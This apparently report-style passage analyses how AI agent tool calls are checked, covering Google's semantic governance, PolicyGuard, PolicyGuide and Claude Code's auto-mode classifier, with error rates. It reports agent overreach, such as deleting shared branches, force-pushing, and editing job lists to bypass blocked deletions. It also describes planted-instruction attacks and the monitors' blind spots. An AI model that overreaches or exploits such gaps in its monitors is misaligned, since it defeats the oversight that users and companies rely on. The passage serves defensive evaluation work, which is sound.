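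The proof concerns missing information, so it does not show that a language model is better than a stateful rule that finds the same fact in the trace. Kang and colleagues count 43 requirements in the airline policy of τ²-bench. Checking 14 of them takes only the call's arguments, and checking another ten takes only earlier tool results, which a stateful rule can read. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, for example on whether the customer confirmed the booking details. A language model judge is most useful for requirements like these.

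### Google's semantic governance policies

Google sells a judge of this kind on its cloud platform under the name semantic governance policies. Faisal (2026), in *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action*, dates the preview to 20 November 2026. A company writes its rules in plain English, and according to Google Cloud, a language model evaluates them as written, with no translation into a policy language. A check takes five steps:

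1. The agent sends its context to its model through a gateway.
2. The model responds with a proposed tool call, and the gateway holds the response.
3. The gateway uses the agent's identity to look up its rules. It sends them to the policy engine with the user's request, the chat history, the list of available tools and the proposed call.
4. A language model in the engine returns ALLOW or DENY with a reason.
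5. If the verdict is ALLOW, the response continues to the agent unchanged. If it is DENY, the engine replaces the tool call with a message, so the agent's host never receives a call to run.

The gateway therefore acts at the point Microsoft's specification calls post_model_call. It can check only the model traffic that reaches it in a form it recognises. The sample settings in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* fail closed if the engine doesn't respond. But the company must also list the request path of every model service its agents use, and the engine gives no verdict on requests whose paths aren't listed.

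A rule can cover all of an agent's tools or only one, and it can name a field such as the amount. One of Google's examples matches the shop's refund limit. The rule forbids automated refunds above $75, and a customer asks for $89. The judge should deny the call, but a fixed threshold enforces such a limit faster and more reliably.

The engine also runs an intent check by default, and a call must pass both this check and the one against the written rules. The intent check works even if the company has written no rules. If the shop switched it off, the judge would consider only the written rules and might allow a lawful marketing email that the customer never asked for. The setting applies to a whole connection to the engine, so the shop could not switch the check off for only one of the tools that share a connection.

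### The unreleased quarterly results

*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Google's worked example, in which a finance team has an agent that can find and open files, email people and delete drafts. The team has written one rule: until the company publishes its earnings, the agent may send the quarterly results only to example.com addresses, "regardless of NDAs, urgency, or the requester's seniority". The agent's model proposes three tool calls.

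| Proposed call | Written policy | User's request | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email the results to the company's controller | Permits it | The user asked for it | Runs |
| Email the results to an outside investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account | Forbids it | The user asked for it | Blocked |
| Delete the drafts in a folder of forecasts, following hidden text in a planning document | Doesn't cover deletion | The user didn't ask for it | Blocked |

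In the second case the judge denies the whole email, including the part addressed to the investor, because the company's rules take precedence over the user's request. A pattern rule could have compared both addresses with example.com, but it would have had much more trouble recognising the results, since an email can disclose them in a phrase such as "we finished a little ahead of forecast". Blocking all outside email would solve that problem but would also stop the agent from arranging a meeting with the investor.

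Google engineer Deepti Sehrawat, quoted by Pogorelec, says verdicts may vary because they come from a language model. Google therefore recommends starting with a dry run, in which the engine logs its verdicts but blocks nothing. Sehrawat also says the engine does not check streamed responses, which a model sends piece by piece as it writes them. A company that wants the check has to turn streaming off, so users wait for the complete reply.

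The third limit is that someone must supply the facts a rule depends on. The judge decides from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so the date of the earnings release must be in the agent's instructions. If the company postpones the release and nobody updates the date, the judge may follow its rule correctly and still allow an early disclosure. Likewise, the judge can apply the shop's consent rule only if it receives the customer's consent record.

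Faisal adds that the engine does not evaluate text-only replies. If the shop's agent promised a customer a $500 refund without calling the refund tool, the engine would not check the promise.

In Google Cloud's sample log, a check on one refund used 1,859 tokens, the word fragments in which model providers measure usage. The verdict and its reason took 43 of them, and the rest was input, so a longer conversation makes each check more expensive. The log does not show how often the judge is wrong. Google has promised a test on AgentDojo, but research systems already provide some evidence about how such judges perform.

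### Checklists in PolicyGuard

PolicyGuard runs its judge only on tool calls that change a record, so lookups add no overhead. Before deployment, a language model writes a checklist for each such tool from the company's policy, and another pass reviews it. The checklist for booking a flight, for example, includes offering insurance and getting a clear "yes" after showing the customer the full details. The judge also receives the original policy and may allow a call that doesn't meet an item if the policy doesn't require that item in the circumstances.

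Kang and colleagues tested this on 50 airline tasks from τ²-bench. The judge always used the same model as the agent, so a stronger model could not account for any improvement. The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed correctly in all four attempts. Zwerdling and colleagues' ToolGuard compiles the policy into code instead.

| Agent's model | No check | ToolGuard | Judge with policy only | Judge with policy and checklist |
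|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

Almost all of the gain came from refusals. The right response was to refuse in 24 of the tasks, and with PolicyGuard all three agents refused all 24 in all four attempts. Without it, GPT-5.4 and Gemini had managed 18. In the 26 tasks that required a change, GPT-5.4 stayed at 5 and Gemini at 6, while Claude rose from 13 to 15. PolicyGuard therefore prevented forbidden changes without reducing the agents' success at permitted ones, but it did little to improve that success. On the retail and telecom tasks, the gain was one task out of 114 in each set.

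The judge blocked 44% of the 247 changes that the GPT-5.4 agent attempted on the airline tasks. All but 14 of these blocks came in tasks where some change was the right outcome. Many of those blocks could still have been correct, because the agent had not yet asked for confirmation, but each block adds a round to the conversation.

In another test, Kang and colleagues removed the conversation from the prompt of the judge that had only the policy. None of the 104 runs that required a change succeeded, compared with 26% when the judge had the conversation, because it could no longer confirm that customers had agreed to anything. Its success on refusal tasks rose from 96% to 99%, so a company that tested its judge only on forbidden requests would have preferred the version without the conversation.

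Using a separate judge also seems to help. When the GPT-5.4 agent reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it completed 50% of tasks reliably, compared with 58% when a separate judge reviewed them.

The checklists contain translation errors like those in compiled rules. The researchers compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand and found that the checklists stated 34 of the policy's 43 requirements exactly, stated eight partially, and omitted one. Two of the 48 checklist items had no basis in the policy, and the checklists allowed some customers three free bags instead of four. Unlike a compiled rule, the judge could catch such errors because it also has the original policy.

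To measure the drawbacks of this flexibility, Yu and colleagues built their own version of PolicyGuard and compared it with NOMOS, their compiled rules. Simulated airline conversations took an average of 37.1 seconds with the judge, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with the rules. The judge required 347 model calls over 250 conversations, while the rules required none. Task success did not differ significantly. When Yu and colleagues replaced the judge's model with one they could run locally, the share of tasks that the agent solved in all five attempts fell to 16%, half the share with NOMOS. A company that wants to keep conversations on its own machines could therefore lose much of the benefit of using a judge, at least with a model of that size.

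### The workflow graph in PolicyGuide

A judge that runs only when the agent tries to change a record cannot correct mistakes that involve no such change. Telecom support has many opportunities for these mistakes, because the agent has to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to do on their own phone and verify the result. *PolicyGuide*, from the same researchers as PolicyGuard, checks the whole procedure instead.

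A language model first converts the policy into a graph, in which each node is a step and each arrow leads to a possible next step. For a refund at the shop, the path might run from identifying the customer to opening the order, comparing the amount with $75, asking a manager if necessary, and paying. Before the agent answers each customer message, the judge starts from the last recorded step and checks the conversation against each step until it finds one that hasn't been satisfied. The agent then receives that step as guidance. Ordinary code stores the customer's position in the graph, so the judge doesn't have to work it out each time.

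The table gives the share of tasks that a GPT-5.4 agent completed correctly in all four attempts.

| Tasks | No check | PolicyGuard | PolicyGuide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (50) | 46% | 58% | 62% |
| Retail (114) | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Telecom (114) | 19% | 20% | 61% |

On telecom tasks, the graph and the separate judge were both necessary. In a subset of 40 tasks, the full system completed 67.5% reliably. Giving the judge the policy text instead of the graph reduced this to 35%, and giving the agent the graph without a judge reduced it to 32.5%. The researchers also checked whether the agent had followed the required steps in order, since the final record can be correct even when the agent skipped a step. The agent reached the right result by a valid route in 56% of telecom runs with PolicyGuide, 18% with no check and 13% with PolicyGuard.

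PolicyGuide is better at guiding an agent than at restraining it. It stops the first unauthorised change after each customer message, but if the agent immediately repeats the call, the change goes through. It also allows calls when the judge returns an error. On the airline tasks that called for refusal, it succeeded reliably on 22 of 24, two fewer than PolicyGuard. The judge costs about $0.40 per conversation, which is noticeable when a customer is asking about a $12 mug. The shop could use PolicyGuide to keep its agent on the right procedure but would still need a fixed rule to enforce the refund limit.

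### A probability threshold in the Decision Gate

A judge that generates no text can use much less compute. The Decision Gate in *Think Before You Act* uses Kev, an open model that returns a probability for each permitted answer to a fixed question. Kev can answer all the questions about a call in a single pass because they share the same call and conversation text.

The gate treats an answer as "yes" if its probability exceeds 5%, so it allows many doubtful calls. Suppose the question is whether the customer agreed to a $20 refund, and Kev gives "yes" a probability of 30%. By that estimate a violation is more likely than not, but the gate still treats the answer as "yes". Raising the threshold to 50% would block this call, but it would also block more calls that are acceptable. A company can tune the threshold for each question if it has labelled examples to measure how often the gate allows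 violations and blocks acceptable calls.

Tests of the gate covered eleven agent models. On telecom tasks, where the gate also checked whether the agent was giving up too early, all eight models tested improved. The share of tasks solved in all three attempts rose by 17 percentage points on average, and from 39.5% to 80.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. On airline tasks, four of six models improved on this measure and two got worse. The telecom gain disappeared when a different model played the simulated customer.

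Much of the improvement on airline tasks came from ordinary code. In a single run of the 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 as the agent, success was as follows:

| Check | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Kev's questions only | 57% |
| Code checks only | 68% |
| Code checks and Kev's questions | 72% |
| Return every change to the agent once, whatever its merits | 50% |

The last row shows that GPT-4.1 gained nothing from a second chance alone. For another agent, gpt-oss-120b, returning every change once helped as much as the full gate, so the judge's verdicts may have contributed nothing in that case. The compiled questions also covered only the policy, not what the user had asked for. In a set of 260 labelled calls from development, 101 were wrong, and 42 of those failed none of the questions.

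Kev's advantage is its price. The researchers estimate that it costs $0.0003 to $0.0017 per airline task, compared with $0.013 to $0.023 for commercial models answering the same questions. Larger versions of Kev were not consistently better. On telecom tasks with Claude Opus 4.6, the 9-billion-parameter version led to a higher success rate than the 27-billion-parameter one.

### When evaluators disagree

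These studies score agents against a benchmark's answer key, which companies don't have for real customer conversations. A company may instead have a judge model read finished conversations and report how many went well. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tests whether the two methods agree.

Im ran 2,160 conversations on 90 airline and retail tasks from τ²-bench, using GPT-4.1 and its smaller version, GPT-4.1-mini, as agents. Four methods then scored each conversation:

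- the benchmark's answer key, which compares the final database with the correct one
- a judge, GPT-4.1-mini, which reads the conversation and tool calls
- the same judge with the policy document added
- a simple check with no model, which compares whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred

Im and a colleague also labelled 120 conversations by hand, without access to the automated scores.

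The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored a conversation twice, but it agreed with the answer key on only 56.2% of conversations. It passed 92% of the 1,007 conversations labeled as failing in the answer key. Because the judge made its errors consistently, and mostly by passing conversations that should have failed, repeating the question or taking a majority vote would not have corrected them.

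In 11 of the hand-labelled conversations, the agent had made a forbidden change, such as cancelling a booking against policy. Im gave the judges complete transcripts of the 120 conversations and added a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows how many of the forbidden changes each method passed, and how many of the 55 entirely correct conversations it failed.

| Method | Forbidden changes passed, of 11 | Correct conversations failed, of 55 |
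|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple check | 0 | 2 |
| Answer key | 0 | 9 |

Adding the policy had almost no effect on the smaller judge, but it made the stronger one fail most of the correct conversations, raising the number wrongly failed from 11 to 40. That increase is too large to dismiss as chance. If the stronger judge had been blocking actions at the shop with the policy added, its false block rate would have been 73% and its miss rate zero, though eleven cases are too few to measure miss rates precisely.

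The simple check did well partly because it used the benchmark's information about whether the right outcome for each task involved changing a record. The shop doesn't know this when a customer writes in, and deciding whether a refund is due is often the whole problem. The check also can't tell a correct refund from one for the wrong amount. According to the human labels, 53 conversations involved a wrong decision about changing a record. The simple check caught 24 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34.

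PolicyGuard had a perfect record on refusal tasks, while Im's judges passed nearly every forbidden change. The results may differ because PolicyGuard's judge considers one proposed call and must look for evidence that each requirement is met, whereas Im's judges gave a verdict on a whole conversation, which might be polite and end well despite a forbidden cancellation. PolicyGuard also used stronger models than GPT-4.1-mini. Nobody has tested which difference matters most, so a result for one judge is weak evidence about another with a different prompt.

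Human annotators also disagree about compliance. Im and the second annotator initially agreed on only 65% of conversations when judging whether the agent had complied with the policy, and on 74% after discussing the criterion and trying again. Measured against their final labels, the four automated methods were right about compliance 60% to 67% of the time, below the 69% that answering "compliant" every time would have scored.

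A single score can therefore mislead the shop. A judge can give consistent but wrong verdicts, catch every violation by blocking nearly everything, or match an answer key that the shop's managers would dispute. The shop would learn more by having two people label a sample of its own conversations, then reporting the judge's miss rate and false block rate separately for each rule. A high false block rate on the consent rule, for example, might only mean that consent records aren't reaching the judge.

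Im tested judges that reviewed agents' changes before they ran. Agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations without a judge, and adding judges did not significantly reduce that rate. In one retail conversation, the judge rejected a legitimate change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The agent had looked this up, but the software gave the judge only the first 800 characters of each message, and the order's status began at character 950. Well over half of the retail tool results were longer than 800 characters, compared with about a quarter of the airline ones. PolicyGuard also shortens long messages, with a limit of 1,500 characters. If a shop's real order records are longer than those in its test data, the same problem might appear only after the judge goes live.

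## Checking whether an action matches what the user asked for

An intent check has to compare an action with the conversation, because each user asks for something different. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives an example from inside the company. Someone asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to set up read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to assign a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. No law forbids granting such a role, and a fixed rule that lets administrators assign roles would have allowed it, but the role gave far more access than the person had asked for.

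Authorisation can also change while the action stays the same. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this with scenarios that keep one operation fixed, such as a refund, and vary only the evidence of permission, such as an active or a revoked delegation. Half of the versions are lawful, so a check that always blocks is wrong half the time. Two of the eight checks tested, both based on open models, were right in all 160 test cases. Qwen3Guard, a harmful-content filter, allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden operations, since a refund isn't harmful in itself. But these scenarios set out the permission in writing, which users seldom do.

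### Overreach, mistakes and planted instructions

An intent check has to infer how far the user's request extends, and it can't observe why the agent proposed the action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, lists four possible causes of a dangerous action: overreach, an honest mistake, an instruction planted in something the agent read, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. Anthropic said it did not currently see the last one in practice. The check should block the action in every case, but the causes leave different evidence, so a check can catch one well and another poorly.

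An agent overreaches when it understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve. One user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are parallel versions of a program's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. A check can catch this by comparing the action with the request, which doesn't mention the server. Overreach has continued with later models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee. Anthropic found that these cases had little real-world effect.

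An agent's call may match the request perfectly even when the agent is honestly mistaken about the facts, such as when it believes that a shared branch is its own. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two commands that auto mode allowed, each exactly what the user had requested. One deployed a project but also overwrote a source file, and the other updated a database but also dropped three of its tables. Comparing the commands with the requests would not have revealed either side effect. The paper's system first runs each command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and gives the approver a short report of what changed. This adds about half a second to each allowed command.

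Whether an intent check catches planted instructions depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an invoice, and hidden text in it leads the agent to email the file to a stranger. The user didn't ask for an email, so the check can block it without detecting the hidden text. But if the user asks the agent to pay the invoice, and someone has altered the account number on it, the payment matches the request, so the check can miss it. *SudoBench* (2026), a benchmark of authorisation decisions, includes planted instructions that no access list can stop, because stopping them requires identifying which content caused the call.

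A blocked call is therefore weak evidence of why the agent made it. If the shop's check stops a $400 refund that nobody requested, staff have to read the trace to find out whether the agent overreached or somebody planted text in a customer's record.

### How auto mode decides

Claude Code used to ask its user before most actions that run commands or change files. Auto mode hands most of these approvals to a judge model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. It became the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers on 14 August 2026. According to Anthropic's *permission modes*, it is now the default for terminal sessions on every plan. A tool call goes through these steps:

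1. Claude Code applies the user's own pattern rules, which can allow a command, block it or require a prompt. It suspends any allow rule that would cover almost any program, such as permission to run anything in Python.
2. It lets the agent read files, and edit those in the project folder, with few exceptions. Anthropic's reason is that developers can review these edits in version control, the software that records each change to the code.
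3. The classifier reads most other calls and answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err towards blocking. A call that passes runs at once.
4. If this first stage objects, the classifier reads the same input again and reasons before deciding. This second verdict is final.
5. After a block, the agent receives a reason and can try another way. Three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, return the decisions to the user.

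The first two steps are fast local checks that keep routine work away from the classifier. Google's intent check, by contrast, covers every tool call its gateway receives. Auto mode also fails closed, so a call that gets no verdict from the classifier doesn't run.

The classifier's prompt has a fixed part and three parts that a company can edit: which systems it trusts, what to block, and which exceptions to make. The classifier compares a call with the block rules, then the exceptions, then what the user authorised. It treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and it treats "Can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction.

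Users can also set limits in conversation. If a user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks the agent from sending code to the server until the user lifts the restriction. But the classifier finds this limit by rereading the conversation, so the limit is lost if Claude Code drops the message when shortening a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule for anything that must never happen.

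Checks can also fail when one agent delegates a task to another. The first agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, and reviews the second agent's work before the first agent reads the results.

### What the classifier doesn't receive

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, except for simple lookups. Claude Code removes the agent's prose and the results of its tool calls.

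The agent's prose could contain a persuasive excuse, such as a claim that the user had implicitly approved the action. But removing it from the classifier's input can also remove the context for a user's reply. If the agent asks whether to delete the server's branches too, and the user answers "yes", the classifier receives the answer without the question. The classifier also can't catch a bad plan that is visible only in the agent's reasoning, so Anthropic treats monitoring of that reasoning as a complementary check.

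The classifier doesn't see tool results, which are the main route for planted instructions, so hostile text on a web page cannot influence it directly. A separate probe scans the results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attack. Without tool results, however, the classifier may not know what a call refers to. If the agent cancels job abc123, which the user never mentioned, the classifier can't tell whose job it is or whether the agent found the ID in a list or invented it.

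Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, had language models judge recorded actions from three coding agents with and without tool results. Even when the request specified whose jobs the agent could cancel, the judges missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without tool results, compared with 4% with them.

Anthropic now gives the classifier some of the missing facts without the text itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code checks for unsaved work and tells the classifier what it found. It also checks whether a code repository is public before the agent sends anything there. Companies can attach their own facts to a tool result. The shop could use the same method to tell a judge which customer an order belongs to, without passing on a delivery note that might contain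 planted text.

When Anthropic also gave the classifier the prose and tool results, it became worse at catching overreach, perhaps because a shorter record is easier to read. With only the tool calls, it had the lowest miss rate but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. This design relies heavily on the user's words. *Ajar* (2026) reports a test in which auto mode allowed every proposed call once the instruction for it appeared in the user's message. An intent check should allow such calls if the user wrote the instruction, but users also paste in text that other people wrote.

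### Anthropic's figures from March 2026

Anthropic first tested the classifier on tool calls from its own employees and on artificial attempts to send data outside the company.

| Test | After the first stage | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 1.8% | 5.7% |

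The second stage removes most of the false blocks but also releases some calls that the first stage was right to stop. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it is based on about nine misses out of 52, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases come from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

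In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but interpreted the user's consent too broadly. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the agent tried to force-push, which overwrites the code's history on the server. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A judge at the shop would have the same difficulty with a customer who writes "please sort this out", which is consent to something but not clearly to cancelling the order.

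The current documentation sets a stricter standard for consent. "You can force-push" no longer lifts a block unless the user also names what makes the action dangerous, such as the branch. The approval covers one action unless the user grants it as a standing permission. Anthropic doesn't give a miss rate for this standard.

Even a low rate of false blocks adds up over a session. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about customers, reports that about 10% of session transcripts at the software company Gusto included a denial, and presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false blocks alone could also explain the figure. If the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of calls, and these errors were independent, about 10% of sessions with 26 checked calls each would include a denial even if the agent never overreached.

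### Human approval as the alternative

Anthropic describes auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had switched off all permission prompts, and arguably a step back for people who review every action carefully. Few users seem to review that carefully. They approved 93% of prompts according to the March article and 97% according to the August one. Since most prompts concern safe commands, a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, so Anthropic ran an experiment.

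The 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, including 800 that testers had approved. It allowed only six that testers had refused.

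The gap is too large to be chance, but the comparison favours auto mode in two ways. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful. The reported results also cover only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

The testers also became less attentive, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports that earlier research on software warnings found the same pattern. It also cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users automatically approve actions more often but interrupt the agent more often too. The prompts may be part of the cause. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) lists a user's complaint that prompts in Claude's desktop app don't explain the command, which encourages people to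 approve without thinking. Many users avoid the prompts altogether, and Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions started with them off.

People may judge approval requests better when the requests are rarer and easier to understand. Users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents for approval, though no doubt often because they want different work rather than safer work. Some customers in Vorwerck's article keep human review for a few kinds of action. A Gusto engineer checks each call by hand when working on production systems, and a manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. The shop could ask a person to approve large refunds and let order lookups run without review.

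Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

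### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, worked with Anthropic for two weeks on inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on both those attacks and others Anthropic had never received. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to the unseen attacks, where the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Anthropic doesn't report how the changes affected false blocks.

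Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test planted instructions. All 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode failed, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a competing coding agent with its own automatic review. But attacks on recent Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even without permission checks. The models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the result, so the test shows little about the classifier.

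The test also used attacks tuned to an older Claude model. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, by an outside researcher (wunderwuzzi, 2026), reports success rates of 60–80% in a small trial of an attack aimed at this setup.

### Vague requests and the 81% miss rate

Miss rates are much higher in tests where nobody attacks the agent and the user's request is vague. In April, researchers at universities in Hong Kong and Zurich tested auto mode on 128 requests for routine computer maintenance (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Permission Gate*). One request was to "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812". The computer also held similar jobs belonging to other people, and an answer key listed the jobs the agent was allowed to cancel.

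The agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 142 of these affected something outside the answer key. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions, a false block rate of 19.8%. With auto mode on, the agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely, compared with 29.7% with no check.

Part of the miss rate comes from edits inside the project folder, which the classifier doesn't check. The test environment kept its lists of jobs and stored objects in project files. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting an object, it often edited the list instead. Of the 93 changes it made this way, 51 were outside the answer key, and all 51 went through. Version control helps little because the edit takes effect before anyone reviews it. On the 160 actions that the classifier did check, the miss rate was 70.3% and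 the false block rate was 31.9%.

The classifier seemed to respond more to danger than to authorisation. When the jobs or services were in a high-impact environment, such as the live system, its false block rate rose from 9.2% to 34.8%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%.

Yang and colleagues repeated the 128 tasks with newer models and published the results in November 2026. They also tested Codex and Qwen Code, an open-source coding agent.

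| Agent | Forbidden actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

None of the three checks blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than acceptable ones. They interfere much less on ordinary work. OpenAI reports that Codex's automatic review approved 99.1% of the actions it received in internal use. Dangerous actions are rare in that traffic, so OpenAI uses artificial cases to measure how often the review misses them.

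### Why the rates differ

The studies of auto mode counted different things as unacceptable.

| Test | Who ran or paid for it | What the check should have blocked | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real overreach, March | Anthropic | Actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later | 17% | 0.4%, on ordinary calls |
| Paid testers, August | Anthropic, through a vendor | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
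| Synthetic attacks, August | Apollo Research with Anthropic | Attacks inserted into coding sessions | 7% | Not reported |
| Vague requests, April | University researchers | Any change outside an answer key | 81% | 19.8% |
| Vague requests, November | University researchers | Any change outside the same answer key | 54% | 37% |

Anthropic had an interest in good results from the tests it ran or paid for, but the gap can be explained without that interest. The classifier can recognize a clearly dangerous command from its text. But a command that cancels a colleague's job looks the same as one that cancels the user's own, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool result that would show the difference. Ji and colleagues say their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side.

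The lower rate in November is not good evidence that auto mode improved. Both the agent's model and the classifier's had changed, and there were only 24 forbidden actions. When Yang and colleagues submitted the same 24 actions again, the classifier missed 10 of them one time and 16 another.

The right verdict on the vague requests is also open to question. Ji and colleagues call their answer key a mechanical reading of each request, but some requests say only "the stale jobs", without "my", and the key still permits actions only on the user's own jobs. Yang and colleagues found that 132 of the 143 forbidden actions in their tests broke rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tool results, so a check could block those actions only by guessing unstated limits.

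A sensible employee given such a request would ask which jobs to cancel. The benchmark scores only allowing and blocking, so stopping to ask about a job the agent was permitted to cancel counts as a false block. Some of those blocks were correct by Anthropic's standard, because its list of actions to block includes responding to "cancel my job" by picking the closest match by name.

### Stating what the user authorised

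Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state the missing limits, such as whose files the agent could delete and in which environment. They reran the checks on the same recorded actions.

| Agent | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
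| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, whereas a stricter threshold usually reduces one and increases the other. Only the change in Codex's false blocks could be due to chance.

Using a stronger model for the check did not have this effect. Misses rose slightly for Codex and Qwen Code. For Claude Code they fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, refused every second-stage request, and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 acceptable actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134. Jing and colleagues found a similar effect in a small model that had to answer in a structured format. It gave no readable verdict in about three quarters of cases, and each failure stopped the action as if the model had judged it forbidden. A company that counts only blocked actions could mistake these failures for strict enforcement.

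Some errors remained after the limits were added to the request. Codex's check rates both how well the user authorised an action and how risky it is. In one run it rated 30 of the forbidden actions as low in authorisation and medium in risk, then approved 16 of them, mostly on the grounds that the effect was small or reversible. That reasoning is acceptable when a request is vague, but not when it sets an explicit limit. If a customer tells the shop's agent not to cancel an order, the agent shouldn't cancel it just because staff could restore it later.

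Stating the limits helped the agents even more than the checks did. When all three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the added sentences, none proposed a forbidden action. Claude Code reached the correct final result in 94% of tasks, up from 25%. This is a best case, because the researchers took the sentences from the answer key. A real user might forget a limit or state it wrongly, and the researchers did not test incomplete statements.

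The shop can't expect customers to write such sentences, but it can supply the limits that never change. For example, it might let the agent change only orders that belong to the customer it is talking to, which a fixed rule can enforce if the order system returns the owner. For details that vary by request, such as whether the customer wants a refund or a replacement, the agent can ask. Auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without clarifying questions, which suits a developer who has left it running overnight, but a customer who is already in the conversation can answer in a few seconds.

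## How the checks are combined

Fixed rules and a judge model will sometimes give different verdicts on the same action. The shop's rules allow a $40 refund that nobody asked for, while a judge may stop it. A rule that treats the word "discount" as marketing stops a receipt containing that word, which a judge would classify as harmless. The shop has to decide in advance which verdict counts, and that decision changes the error rates, the delay and the cost, even if neither check changes.

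### Union and appeal

Let m1 and f1 be the miss rate and false block rate of the first check, and m2 and f2 those of the second.

In a union, either check can block an action, so it runs only if both allow it. If the checks' errors are independent, both miss a dangerous action with probability m1 × m2, and both allow an acceptable one with probability (1 − f1)(1 − f2). The false block rate is therefore 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2).

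In an appeal, the second check reviews only the actions the first one blocked and may release them. A dangerous action stays blocked only if both checks catch it, which happens with probability (1 − m1)(1 − m2). An acceptable action stays blocked only if both checks wrongly flag it.

| Arrangement | Miss rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|
| Union | m1 × m2 | 1 − (1 − f1)(1 − f2) |
| Appeal | 1 − (1 − m1)(1 − m2) | f1 × f2 |

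A union blocks an action if either of two checks blocks it. If the checks err independently, this multiplies their miss rates and roughly adds their false-block rates. In an appeal, a second check reviews only the actions the first one blocked, and an action stays blocked only if both checks block it. This multiplies the false-block rates and roughly adds the miss rates. Claude Code's auto mode uses an appeal, and its second stage cut false blocks from 8.5% to 0.4% while raising misses from 6.6% to 17%.

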